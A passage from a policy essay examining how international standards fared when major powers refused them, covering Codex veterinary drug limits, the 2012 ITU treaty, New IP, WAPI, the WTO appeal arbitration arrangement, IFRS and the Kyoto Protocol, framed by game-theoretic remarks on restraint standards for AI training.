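Developers' interests in a standard can conflict once a government attaches consequences to it. A test method helps every developer as long as it only produces a score. If a certain score delays a model's release, each developer wants a strict test for its competitors and an easier one for itself. A dispute over a seemingly technical detail, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, may then be about whether a company can sell its product.

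Trade rules can encourage compliance. If a large market admits only products that meet a restraint standard, an outsider that rejects the standard loses sales there. In the first restraint example, the outsider was 2 points better off than if it had complied, so losing sales worth 3 points would be enough to make it comply. Trade rules work best for products that inspectors can check at the point of sale, and less well for models that a government trains and uses in secret.

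Beliefs about danger can also turn a standard from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose that a single uncontrolled project anywhere could cause a disaster. Each power still loses 6 points by limiting training, but each now gains 8 points of safety only if both limit it. If both do, each ends up with 2 points. If only one does, it loses 6 and the other gets nothing. Each power is now better off complying if the other complies, and on these numbers it should do so only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will too.

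A small advantage from racing alone can bring the dilemma back. If the outsider would gain 3 points of business or military power by racing alone, compared with 2 points from joint restraint, it is again tempted to refuse. Two governments could therefore disagree about which type of standard a proposed limit is, because one fears the technology more or expects less from winning. Whether a limit on AI training could work without both the United States and China depends partly on which view is right.

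## Food, telecoms and wireless standards that major powers refused

The EU has refused international limits on growth drugs in meat, the United States refused a telecoms treaty, and China tried to replace the international security standard for Wi-Fi with its own. Enough time has passed in all three cases to see what users did afterwards.

### How trade law gave food standards legal weight

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963. It adopts most food standards by consensus, but if consensus fails, a simple majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions, is enough. For drugs given to farm animals, a panel of scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), first estimates how much residue people can safely eat. The governments in Codex then set a maximum residue limit, the largest amount of the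 drug that may remain in the meat.

Before 1995, a government that disliked a limit set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission could leave it out of national law. The Commission asked its members to report which standards they accepted, but few did. According to a 1993 Commission report, only about 10% of members had told it they accepted pesticide limits under its revised procedures.

The WTO opened in January 1995 with a separate treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. Like the agreement on technical barriers to trade, it requires governments to base their rules on international standards and favours rules that conform to them, but it also names Codex as a source of those standards. A government may set stricter rules than Codex if it has a scientific justification or a risk assessment to support them.

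Codex standards stayed voluntary after that, but exporters could now use them in trade cases, as Peru later did over sardines.

### The vote on beef hormones

American farmers have used growth hormones in cattle since the 1950s, because treated animals grow faster on less feed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) reports that about 90% of cattle on US feedlots are treated. European consumers turned against the practice after a 1970s scandal over the illegal use of a synthetic hormone in French veal. A European ban on meat from treated animals took full effect in 1989, and the United States responded with 100% duties on selected European foods.

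Codex members voted against adopting limits for the hormones in 1991. Codex took up the question again in 1995, at its first meeting after the WTO opened. Spain, speaking for the EU countries, moved to postpone the decision on five hormones and lost 31 to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report on the session lists each country's vote on the postponement. China and the United States voted against it and Russia voted for it, but the report does not show how China or Russia voted on the limits because that ballot was secret.

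The European Community, the EU's trade arm, was only an observer. Its representative protested that the secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain distanced themselves from that threat, and the United Kingdom distanced itself from the whole statement. The Community joined Codex as a full member in 2003.

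Codex members also considered limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. They postponed the decision by 33 votes to 31 and had still not adopted the limits twenty years later, as DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) describes.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind member countries (Hansard, 1995). Britain wanted the ban lifted, but the other EU agriculture ministers outvoted it and introduced stricter checks and penalties, The Independent reported.

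### What the trade rulings did to the ban

The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, and in August 1997 a panel found three breaches of the food safety agreement. According to a 1998 account on a University of Reading website, the panel had treated Codex standards as mandatory, and the Appellate Body reversed two of the three findings. The appeal judges held that a government required to "base" a rule on an international standard does not have to conform to that standard.

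The EU still lost, because its ban was not based on a risk assessment. The WTO Appellate Body allowed governments to rely on another country's assessment, and in some cases on respected scientists who disagreed with the majority, but the results had to reasonably support the ban. The European studies examined the cancer risk from these hormones in general, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

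The ban also covered a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, for which Codex had no limit at the time. The EU lost on that hormone too, again because it lacked a risk assessment. The ban would therefore have failed even without any Codex limits, so the narrow 1995 vote on those limits mattered less to the outcome than either side had expected.

The EU accepted the penalty and kept its ban on hormone-treated meat. From July 1999 the United States charged 100% duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the arbitrators' estimate of lost US exports, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada's retaliation was worth C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In 2003 the EU gave the ban a new legal basis, prohibiting one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally. A 2008 WTO ruling allowed both the sanctions and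 the ban to continue.

In a 2009 settlement, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without growth hormones, and the United States suspended its duties. The quota eventually reached 45,000 tonnes a year. By 2016 American ranchers were complaining that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled it.

Ten years after the vote, the EU had lost some exports over its refusal but had not changed its law. Countries that allowed the hormones, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Mexico, went on allowing them, but this is weak evidence of Codex's influence because some of those approvals were much older than its limits. China's promise to apply Codex limits to synthetic hormones in imported beef, made in a January 2020 trade deal with the United States, is better evidence. China made the promise under American pressure, but the two governments used the Codex numbers when they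 needed a figure.

### Ractopamine, 69 votes to 67

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. JECFA's proposed limits reached the last of the eight steps in the Codex procedure in 2008, but members could not agree on them for the next four years, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). The European Food Safety Authority had concluded that the data were too weak to set a safe daily intake. China was concerned because its consumers eat more organ meat. According to a paper from the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), JECFA replied that a separate limit for lung might be needed if people in China ate a lot of it, but that this did not affect its limits for other tissues.

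In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU requested a secret ballot, although its representative had condemned one in 1995. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records three votes. Members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to decide on adoption, and by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. UN News (2012) adds that seven members abstained, and gives the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

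The EU refused the result at once. Its statement, reprinted in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), named China, Russia and India among the other countries that would not approve the drug. That October, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a set of draft conclusions for EU ministers, argued that adoption by slim majorities undermined the credibility of Codex standards. It also asked whether members could suspend a draft standard until they reached consensus. Some governments also wanted any vote to require a large majority. One clause, to which others objected, proposed reviewing what Europe paid towards Codex.

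Governments and companies mostly followed the large importers. In December 2012 Russia began to demand proof that meat was free of ractopamine, and early the next year it shut out most American meat. China rejected the Codex limit and kept its ban. In October 2019 Tyson and JBS, two of the biggest American pork companies, announced that they were removing the drug from their supply so that they could sell to China, even though US law allowed it and Codex had declared a safe level of it.

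Taiwan, by contrast, allowed American beef with ractopamine residues in 2012. Its spokesman said the Codex result would "only be used as reference", according to eFeedLink's *Codex decision will not stir Taiwan's US beef policy* (2012), and the government had already been moving towards allowing the beef. No exporting country brought a WTO case over the ractopamine bans in the ten years after the Codex vote, although the prospect of one was a large part of the reason to fight for the limits. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained at the time that a Codex limit made it easier to challenge importers such as China and the EU.

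### Whether Codex lost its users

Codex has little authority over ractopamine in the markets that refused its limits, but it seems to have lost very little authority on everything else. The 2012 session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and more than 150 provisions on food additives. The EU and the United States wrote a joint paper at that session asking for more money for the scientific panels, which suggests that the dispute had not turned them against Codex.

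Members split again over zilpaterol, a growth drug for cattle. In 2012 the EU and others tried to keep JECFA from evaluating it, arguing that they would block consensus anyway. In 2022 supporters won a vote to move the limits to the fifth step, then asked to skip the remaining steps. That required two-thirds of the members present, or 87 votes, and they got 84, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. The manufacturer, Merck, had stopped selling the drug in the United States and Canada years earlier, so the American campaign was at least partly about precedent.

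Codex members adopted the growth promoter limits in 2023 by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) quotes China's delegation calling this the second "failure of Codex" it had witnessed, because members had again decided by voting. The EU said it would keep refusing meat from animals given the growth promoter. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) reports that members adopted every other standard at the session by consensus, including 426 pesticide limits. The EU recorded reservations on some of those but did not force a vote.

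Attendance also rose, from 144 member countries in 2012 to 158 in 2023. Only 69 took part in the 1995 hormone ballot. These figures are limited evidence that countries use Codex standards, because governments may attend to protect themselves from standards they don't intend to follow, and the count of adopted limits measures only what Codex produces. Still, the three objectors kept sending delegates and negotiating on other foods, and China later adopted Codex limits that it had no duty to adopt. This fits a loss of agreement on a handful of growth drugs much better than a loss of users.

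### The telecoms treaty that 55 countries did not sign

In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) met in Dubai to update the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect international calls and settle the bills. ITU conferences may vote, but the secretary-general had promised that this one would work by consensus. Either way, a new treaty binds only the states that accept it.

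The dispute was about the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover internet addresses and naming but dropped the proposal during the conference. In the milder text that remained, one article asked states to try to keep networks secure, another asked them to act against spam, and a non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in discussions of internet policy. The United States objected that governments could use the spam article to justify inspecting and censoring messages. Supporters pointed out that the treaty's first article excluded the content of communications.

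The promised consensus broke down on the second-to-last day. African states wanted the preamble to recognise a right of governments to access international telecom services, which mattered to countries under sanctions. Iran called for a vote, and the text passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The American delegation announced soon afterwards that it would not sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed in Dubai, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Korea, and 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, India and nearly all of the EU.

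Very little changed in practice. The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that had joined it, while the 1988 version still applied between them and the rest. Phone and internet traffic flowed between the two groups as before, because by 2012 companies were setting most of their terms in private contracts and hardly depended on either version.

The ITU kept its members, too. The same countries went on sharing out radio frequencies at its conferences in 2015 and 2019, where a split would have caused interference for everyone. Expert groups discussed the telecoms treaty until 2022 without agreeing whether it needed another revision. That year, ten years after refusing the treaty, the United States still thought the organisation worth leading and put forward Doreen Bogdan-Martin for secretary-general. She won with 139 of the 172 votes, against a Russian rival.

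### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, with Chinese telecom operators and China's industry ministry, proposed that the ITU start work on "New IP", a redesign of the Internet Protocol. The existing protocol sends data in packets without guaranteeing when they will arrive. New IP would let networks guarantee delivery times, for uses such as remote surgery, and would build identity and security checks into the packets.

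ITU standards of this kind are voluntary, but the study groups that write them decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can stop a project before it starts. The United States and European countries opposed the proposal, partly because they feared its identity checks would help a state cut off users it disliked. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, replied in March 2020 that it could extend current technology to meet the stated needs and that a parallel design would harm compatibility.

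By the end of 2020 the ITU groups had declined to take up the work. Chinese companies continued parts of it under other names, notably "IPv6+", which adds features to the current version of the protocol, so it still works with everyone else's equipment. As far as anyone can tell, no rival internet emerged, because a network that could not reach the existing one would have had few users even in China.

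### WAPI, China's wireless security standard

Wi-Fi products follow a family of standards called 802.11. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, writes these standards, and ISO and the IEC adopt them. Researchers had publicly broken the original encryption by 2001. China responded with a different security method called WAPI. In 2003 the government ordered that all wireless network equipment sold in the country use it, with a final deadline of June 2004.

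The government shared WAPI's secret cipher only with a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of those companies, often a competitor, and show it their designs. Intel said it would stop shipping its Wi-Fi chips to China. In March 2004 three members of the US cabinet wrote to Beijing in protest, and the next month China agreed to postpone the mandate indefinitely.

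China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, where it competed with the IEEE's own security fix, 802.11i. The national bodies voted on both in a ballot that closed in March 2006. 802.11i passed, while WAPI fell well short of the two-thirds it needed. China's standards agency appealed, accusing the IEEE of unfair tactics, but lost. It later resubmitted WAPI and withdrew it in 2011.

WAPI survived in China through government purchasing and phone licensing. From 2006 the government favored WAPI equipment in its own purchasing. Around 2009 the ministry that licenses mobile phones began to allow Wi-Fi in phones that also supported WAPI. The first iPhone officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi, and the version that followed in 2010 had both Wi-Fi and WAPI. Chip makers added WAPI at little cost, but most people kept connecting through ordinary Wi-Fi.

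The cipher itself did eventually become part of an ISO/IEC encryption standard, in 2021, under the name SM4. China had published it in 2006, which let outsiders look for weaknesses.

### Votes, markets and security claims

| | Growth drugs in meat | 2012 telecoms treaty | New IP | WAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Adopted 33–29, 69–67 and 88–49 | 89 signed, 55 did not | No consensus to begin | Failed a two-thirds ballot |
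| Legal force | Voluntary, but useful in trade cases | Binding on states that joined | Voluntary | Mandatory in China, until postponed |
| Safety or security claim | Residues might harm people | Security rules might permit censorship | Identity checks might permit shut-offs | Early Wi-Fi was insecure, but WAPI was secret |
| Later use | Exporters supply each market separately | Two versions coexist | Parts continue under other names | Chinese phones carry both methods |

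The margin of a vote made little difference to whether the losers accepted the result. The EU refused Codex limits that passed by four votes, by two and by 39. The narrow votes gave it a good argument about legitimacy, but it still refused the limit that passed by the wide margin in 2023. China complained about the vote itself, not the margin. None of the three votes would have met ISO's two-thirds threshold.

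Market size mattered more, at least when companies could easily accommodate a refusal. American companies stopped using ractopamine to satisfy China because pigs raised without it needed only a little extra feed and could be sold anywhere. Phone makers could likewise put two security methods on one chip. Both solutions are adapters, which make a split less burdensome in the model of when splits are worthwhile, and they helped the refusing power as well as everyone else. China had no such option in 2004. It was a huge market for laptops, but it depended on foreign chips, and a threat to stop supplying them was enough to defeat its wireless security mandate.

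The claims about health and security are harder to judge, because most were partly true and also convenient for those making them. Early Wi-Fi was insecure, but requiring a secret Chinese cipher also helped Chinese firms. Many European farmers supported the hormone ban because it kept out cheaper beef. Publishing the evidence did more to settle such questions in wireless than in food. Engineers could test the WAPI cipher once China released it, but another study of ractopamine could not resolve objections from Europeans who disliked growth drugs on principle or worried about the animals.

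### Does legal force make adoption harder?

Many trade lawyers would conclude from Codex that giving standards more legal force should lead to more objections, closer votes and more open refusals. On this view, a government has no reason to fight over the text of a purely voluntary standard, because it can ignore it. Once another country can use the standard against it in court, the government has to stop the standard from being adopted.

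Records from 1995 support this. France reserved its position on some cereal standards because other countries could cite even their optional provisions at the WTO. Codex members complained that their session was too short, because trade law had made the standards more important and many issues now needed longer debate. The draft EU conclusions on ractopamine also began with the legal weight that Codex had gained from the WTO. The dispute over WAPI, China's wireless security standard, is another example. ISO approval would have given China a defence in trade law if it made the standard mandatory again, so both sides had a reason to try to win the ballot.

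The dispute over hormone-treated meat began before the WTO existed. Europe had banned the meat, the United States had retaliated, and Codex members had voted down proposed hormone limits in 1991. Negotiators were already drafting the trade agreement by then, so some governments may have acted with it in mind, but it can hardly explain the ban itself.

Legal force alone does not explain which standards met resistance. The 426 pesticide limits of 2023 had the same standing in trade law as the zilpaterol limit, yet they were adopted by consensus. The growth drugs were different because Codex would be declaring safe a practice that several large markets had made illegal. New IP met fierce resistance even though it was a voluntary proposal with almost no legal force. In Dubai, a nonbinding resolution was among the main reasons countries refused to sign.

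The fights also continued after the legal force of Codex standards declined, which suggests that legal force was not the main cause. The 1998 appeal ruling let governments depart from Codex limits if they had assessed the risks scientifically, and since December 2019 a country that loses a food case at the WTO has been able to appeal to a tribunal that lacks the judges to hear the case. Codex members still fought over zilpaterol in 2022 and 2023 much as they had over ractopamine.

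These disputes are all famous, so they are a poor sample for measuring how often a standard's legal force causes trouble. They do suggest that legal force seldom creates a conflict but makes an existing one more serious. For a body choosing what to standardise, a clash with a major power's existing law is probably a better warning sign than the standard's legal status.

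## Bodies that carried on without a major power

The EU stayed in Codex and the United States stayed in the ITU, so neither body had to work without the power that had rejected its decisions. In three other cases, the remaining countries went ahead without a major power. Some WTO members built a substitute for the paralysed Appellate Body, most of the world adopted accounting standards that American companies do not use at home, and the Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States. The substitute appeal system is still gaining members, and the countries that adopted the accounting standards still use them, but Kyoto lost countries until another treaty replaced it.

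### Appeals among willing WTO members

Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In 2020, 16 WTO members, counting the EU as one, promised to use it for appeals under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Governments had used Article 25 only once before, to settle a factual matter in a copyright case (Pelc, 2024, *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*). The MPIA works in four steps.

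1. When one participant brings a case against another, the two sign an arbitration agreement within 60 days of the panel's creation and notify the WTO.
2. The panel hears the case and gives its report to the two sides. A side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work before the report goes to the whole membership, which keeps the case away from the empty Appellate Body.
3. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, decide the points of law, normally within 90 days.
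4. Their award binds both sides at once. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, and the membership can refuse only if every member agrees to.

No step in the MPIA process needs the consensus of the whole WTO membership, so the United States cannot block it by withholding consent. Some former WTO negotiators argue that the MPIA rewrites the dispute rules and therefore needed every member's approval. American officials called it an "ersatz Appellate Body" and "the China-EU arrangement". Its defenders reply that it is only a political promise to use an existing clause in a certain way. If so, as Pelc points out, nobody would have formal grounds to challenge a participant that broke the promise.

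The founders also changed some of the old procedures that the United States had complained about. They set word limits for submissions and awards, and they let arbitrators propose that the parties drop some claims to save time.

Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 states, so there are 35 participants if the EU counts once. China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom belong, but the United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia do not. The trade figure probably includes members' trade with outsiders, but the arrangement protects only the smaller amount of trade between participants.

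Governments seem to join the MPIA for practical reasons. Pelc compared 132 WTO members, again counting the EU as one, and found that a country was more likely to join in 2020 if it faced many trade barriers that it might want to challenge. The number of barriers it had put up itself made no clear difference, nor did how differently it voted from the United States at the UN. Japan ranked as the most likely next member in the model, and it joined in 2023. South Korea ranked second and has still not joined. When the United Kingdom joined in June 2025, its government said there was "no immediate prospect" of ending the impasse (*The UK Joins the MPIA*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025).

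### Two awards, and some rulings that nobody appealed

The MPIA had resolved two appeals by March 2026, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In December 2022 arbitrators ruled mostly for the EU over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. But in 2024 the EU opened a further case, arguing that Colombia had still not complied.

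The other award, in July 2025, went against China. Chinese courts had been ordering owners of telecoms patents not to sue in other countries while a Chinese case was running, and threatening daily fines if they did. A panel rejected most of the EU's complaint, but the arbitrators reversed the panel's central finding. This is better evidence of authority than the fries case, because China had mostly won before the panel and would have been safer outside the MPIA.

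Some counts also include a third appeal award, on Turkish rules that favoured locally made medicines. Türkiye does not belong to the MPIA and agreed with the EU to use Article 25 for that dispute only.

It is harder to say how often the MPIA has led a loser to accept a first ruling. Pelc reports that participants had notified arbitration agreements in all 11 of their disputes that had reached a panel at the time, and that only one was appealed. Costa Rica accepted a 2022 ruling against its restrictions on Mexican avocados, and Australia accepted a 2024 ruling over its duties on Chinese wind towers, railway wheels and steel sinks. Participants settled other disputes, including one between Canada and Australia over wine and one between China and Australia over barley.

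The losing side accepted the panel's ruling in at least two disputes, but nobody can show that the MPIA was the reason they did. Australia and China were repairing their relations at the time and might have settled their trade disputes anyway. The WTO counted five panel reports adopted without appeal in the two years to March 2026, but that figure covers all WTO members, not just MPIA participants.

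The Appellate Body's case law may also have made first rulings easier to accept. For *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, Howse read all the panel reports issued between the end of the Appellate Body and 2023 and found that panels still mostly followed its earlier decisions. A government that can roughly predict the outcome of an appeal has less reason to bring one. The Appellate Body has therefore kept some authority without any judges, although some Americans had hoped that closing it would free panels from its precedents.

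Pelc also tested whether the MPIA affected trade policy before any dispute began, using a database of new trade measures from 2008 to 2022. Countries imposed an average of 1.3 harmful measures a year on each trading partner. The figure was about 0.6 to 0.9 lower when both countries belonged to the MPIA. The difference was not visible in 2020 and was largest in 2022, which is consistent with governments slowly adjusting to the risk of losing a case.

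The result is only suggestive, because the study compared different pairs of countries as well as the same pairs over time. It controlled for factors such as the size of their economies and how much they traded, but countries that already treated one another well may simply have joined together. The study's "harmful" measures also include many that are legal under WTO rules.

### Why the arrangement cannot reach the United States

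Arbitration under Article 25 needs the consent of both sides, and the United States has never agreed to it for an appeal. An MPIA participant that wins a panel ruling against the United States is therefore no better off than a country outside the MPIA. This happened to China, a founding member, when the United States appealed the ruling on clean energy tax credits to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

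The EU has tried to fill this gap with a law that, since 2021, has let it retaliate against a country that blocks an EU case by appealing into the void and refuses to arbitrate. Pelc thinks such retaliation would break WTO rules, because the EU would not wait for the WTO's permission. It would also be a little hypocritical, because the EU appealed into the void against Russia in August 2020.

The United States could make appeals harder for the participants by opposing the support they get from the WTO. The WTO pays the arbitrators from its budget, and its staff assist them. American officials objected to this in 2020, but not as strongly as they could have in the budget committee. If they objected more strongly now, the participants could probably pay for two or three appeals a year themselves, but they would lose the staff's experience.

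The MPIA's members still say it will end when the Appellate Body returns, as originally intended. But *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) describes dispute reform as a "footnote" at the ministers' meeting in Yaoundé, so the temporary system may last for a long time.

### Accounting standards that American companies do not use

Investors can compare companies more easily if all of them measure revenue, debts and losses in the same way. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for this purpose. The EU has required its listed companies to use them since 2005. American companies instead use US GAAP (Generally Accepted Accounting Principles), written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which is also private.

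In the Norwalk Agreement of 2002, the two boards promised to remove the differences between their rules and to coordinate their future work. Their greatest success was a nearly identical standard on revenue in 2014. They failed to agree on bank loans, among other subjects. Under the American rule, a bank records all the losses it expects over the life of a loan on the day it lends the money. Under IFRS, it starts with the losses from defaults that might happen in the next 12 months, and moves to the lifetime figure only if the loan becomes much riskier. A bank that expects to lose $1 million from defaults in the first year and $4 million over the whole life of its new loans would first record a loss of $4 million under the American rule and $1 million under IFRS.

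The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had to decide whether American companies should switch to IFRS. In 2008 it proposed a timetable that might have moved them from 2014. In July 2012 its staff published a report that found little support for adopting the standards outright and made no recommendation. Companies worried about the cost, and many laws and contracts referred to US GAAP. Some people also did not want to depend on a foreign board. The plan lapsed without a final vote by the commissioners, so the US never formally rejected IFRS.

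By then the SEC had already opened the American market to IFRS in another way. Foreign companies listed in New York used to have to reconcile their accounts, which means recalculating their profit and net worth under American rules. In 2007 the SEC dropped this requirement for companies that use IFRS. The SEC's rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*, covers only the standards exactly as the IASB issues them, so a company that uses a national variant must still reconcile. The United States was therefore rewarding foreign companies for following the full international text, even though its own companies did not use it. The EU has accepted US GAAP accounts from American companies since 2009, so companies from each side can raise money in the other's market without restating their accounts.

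The number of countries requiring IFRS for public companies grew quickly and then levelled off. It was nearly 120 in 2016, according to *The Global Financial Reporting Language* (2016), a booklet from the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent organisation. It was 144 out of 166 jurisdictions in 2018, and the audit firm RSM put it at over 140 in November 2025. Some of the early growth may come from the foundation adding countries to its survey.

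Counting countries also makes the standards look more universal than they are. The IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018) shows that the 144 produced only 47% of the world's output, because the United States, China and Japan were not among them. Japan lets companies choose IFRS, and China has similar standards of its own. Official promises are an even weaker guide to actual use. The IFRS Foundation (2018) listed only eight jurisdictions without a public commitment to a single set of global standards based on IFRS, and the United States was not one of them.

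The American concession is not permanent. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, urged the foundation to put its accounting board, the IASB, ahead of its newer board for climate and other sustainability reporting standards. He warned that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", according to Accounting Today's *SEC chair threatens IFRS recognition*. Atkins had voted for that decision as a commissioner. Voluntary contributions made up 61% of the foundation's £67.6 million income in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*.

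The SEC had not carried out the threat by the summer of 2026. It proposed changes to the rules for American companies but left those for foreign companies alone for the time being, according to Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*. If it brought back reconciliation, foreign companies listed in New York would face higher costs and some might leave, but a French company listed only in Paris would be unaffected.

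### The Kyoto Protocol after 2001

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5% below 1990 levels. China, India and other developing countries joined without limits. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001.

His decision nearly prevented the treaty from taking effect. It needed at least 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% and Russia 17.4%. Without the United States, the others could still reach 63.9%, but without Russia as well, only 46.5%.

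The American refusal thus gave Russia a veto and made it harder to do without other hesitant countries. In 2001 the EU and its partners let Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon that their forests absorb, which made their targets easier to meet. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the WTO, and President Putin promised in return to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

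Russia gave up very little, because its target was its 1990 emissions level and its emissions had fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed. It expected to sell its spare allowances even without the United States, which would have been the biggest buyer.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2009 they were about 17% above. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect a year later, just before the first commitment period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on foreign credits, and that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. The penalty for missing a target was a tougher target in the next period, so a country could escape it by leaving or by refusing to take another target.

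The 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for its full first period all met their emissions targets, nine of them using credits or allowances from abroad. But the collapse of industry in eastern Europe and the financial crisis of 2008 caused much of the fall in emissions.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused Kyoto targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the share of the world's emissions under binding targets fell from roughly a quarter in the first period to about 15%. The amendment that created the second period needed 144 countries to accept it and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

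By then countries had moved to the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each sets its own target. They must submit targets and report on progress, but have no legal duty to reach them. This softer design brought in both the United States and China, though the United States has since left twice. The protocol still exists in law but has no targets left to enforce. Negotiators reused much of its technical work on counting emissions and issuing credits.

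The United States was not the only cause of this decline. China was a party to the treaty, and its annual carbon dioxide emissions grew between 1997 and 2012 by more than the EU's annual total. Kyoto would probably have needed replacing even if the United States had ratified it.

### What separates the outcomes

| | Appeal arrangement | IFRS | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members gain from one another's compliance without the objector | Yes, in disputes between them | Yes, between their markets | Yes, but each pays for its own cuts and outsiders gain too |
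| The objector's firms need access | Little | Some | Almost none |
| The objector can undo the benefit | In part, through the WTO budget | In part, for companies listed in New York | Largely, by emitting more |

The benefits members get from each other seem to matter most. An award between the EU and China is worth as much to them whether or not the United States takes part. An investor comparing French and Brazilian companies benefits from shared accounting rules even if American companies follow different ones. By contrast, the emissions cuts made by Kyoto's members also benefited countries that made none.

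Restraint standards, like coordination standards, can survive a major power's refusal. The MPIA depends on restraint, since each government would like the others to accept lost appeals while it stays free to ignore its own. It holds together because its members can keep the benefit to themselves, which Kyoto's members could not do. The EU will arbitrate appeals with China, a fellow member, but will still block a ruling won by an outsider by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

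The prospect of gaining access to foreign companies or markets helps explain whether a major power accommodates a standard it objects to. American stock exchanges wanted foreign listings and American investors wanted foreign shares, so the SEC had a reason to accept IFRS accounts. The Kyoto Protocol's members had no similar access to offer the United States, because American manufacturers could sell in Europe without limiting their emissions.

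In 2012 the EU tried to create such a link for airlines by charging them for the carbon emitted over the full length of flights into and out of Europe. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress authorized the US government to do the same. The EU then suspended the charge on flights to and from other continents. A market can serve this purpose only if those who control it are willing to close it and accept retaliation.

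A major power's ability to undo a benefit can be enough to make an arrangement fail. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, European governments set up a company called INSTEX to let their firms trade with Iran without using dollars. The members wanted the trade and the scheme was legal in Europe, but it failed, largely because European banks feared provoking the United States, as Pelc notes in comparing it with the MPIA. American officials can criticise a WTO arbitration, but they have no similar power over the three arbitrators or the two governments in the case.

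### The objection that three cases prove little

Three cases chosen with their outcomes already known cannot test an explanation that has three conditions. Almost any difference between Kyoto and the other two would explain the outcomes just as well. One such difference is cost. A government loses an appeal now and then, and a company changes its accounting system once, but a limit on emissions affects power stations, factories and cars for years. Cost might therefore explain why Kyoto did not survive the American refusal while the other two continued. The cases also leave out workarounds that governments discussed but never launched. Including them would probably make it look harder to continue without a major power.

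The treaty against anti-personnel landmines fits the three conditions badly. It took effect in 1999 and gained more than 160 members, but the United States, China, Russia and India stayed out. Members give up a weapon that outsiders keep and can use whenever they like, and they have no market to offer outsiders. Yet no member left for 25 years, and members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, although by the reasoning above they should have drifted away as Kyoto's members did.

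The likely reason is that many governments gained from giving up mines regardless of what other countries did. Mines stay in the ground after a war and often kill farmers and children in the country that laid them. Many armies also thought they could manage without mines. None of the three conditions covers a standard that is worth following even when others don't follow it.

That gain varied by country. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. All of them border Russia, which had never joined and was using mines on a large scale.

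## Who is setting frontier AI standards, and who has refused them

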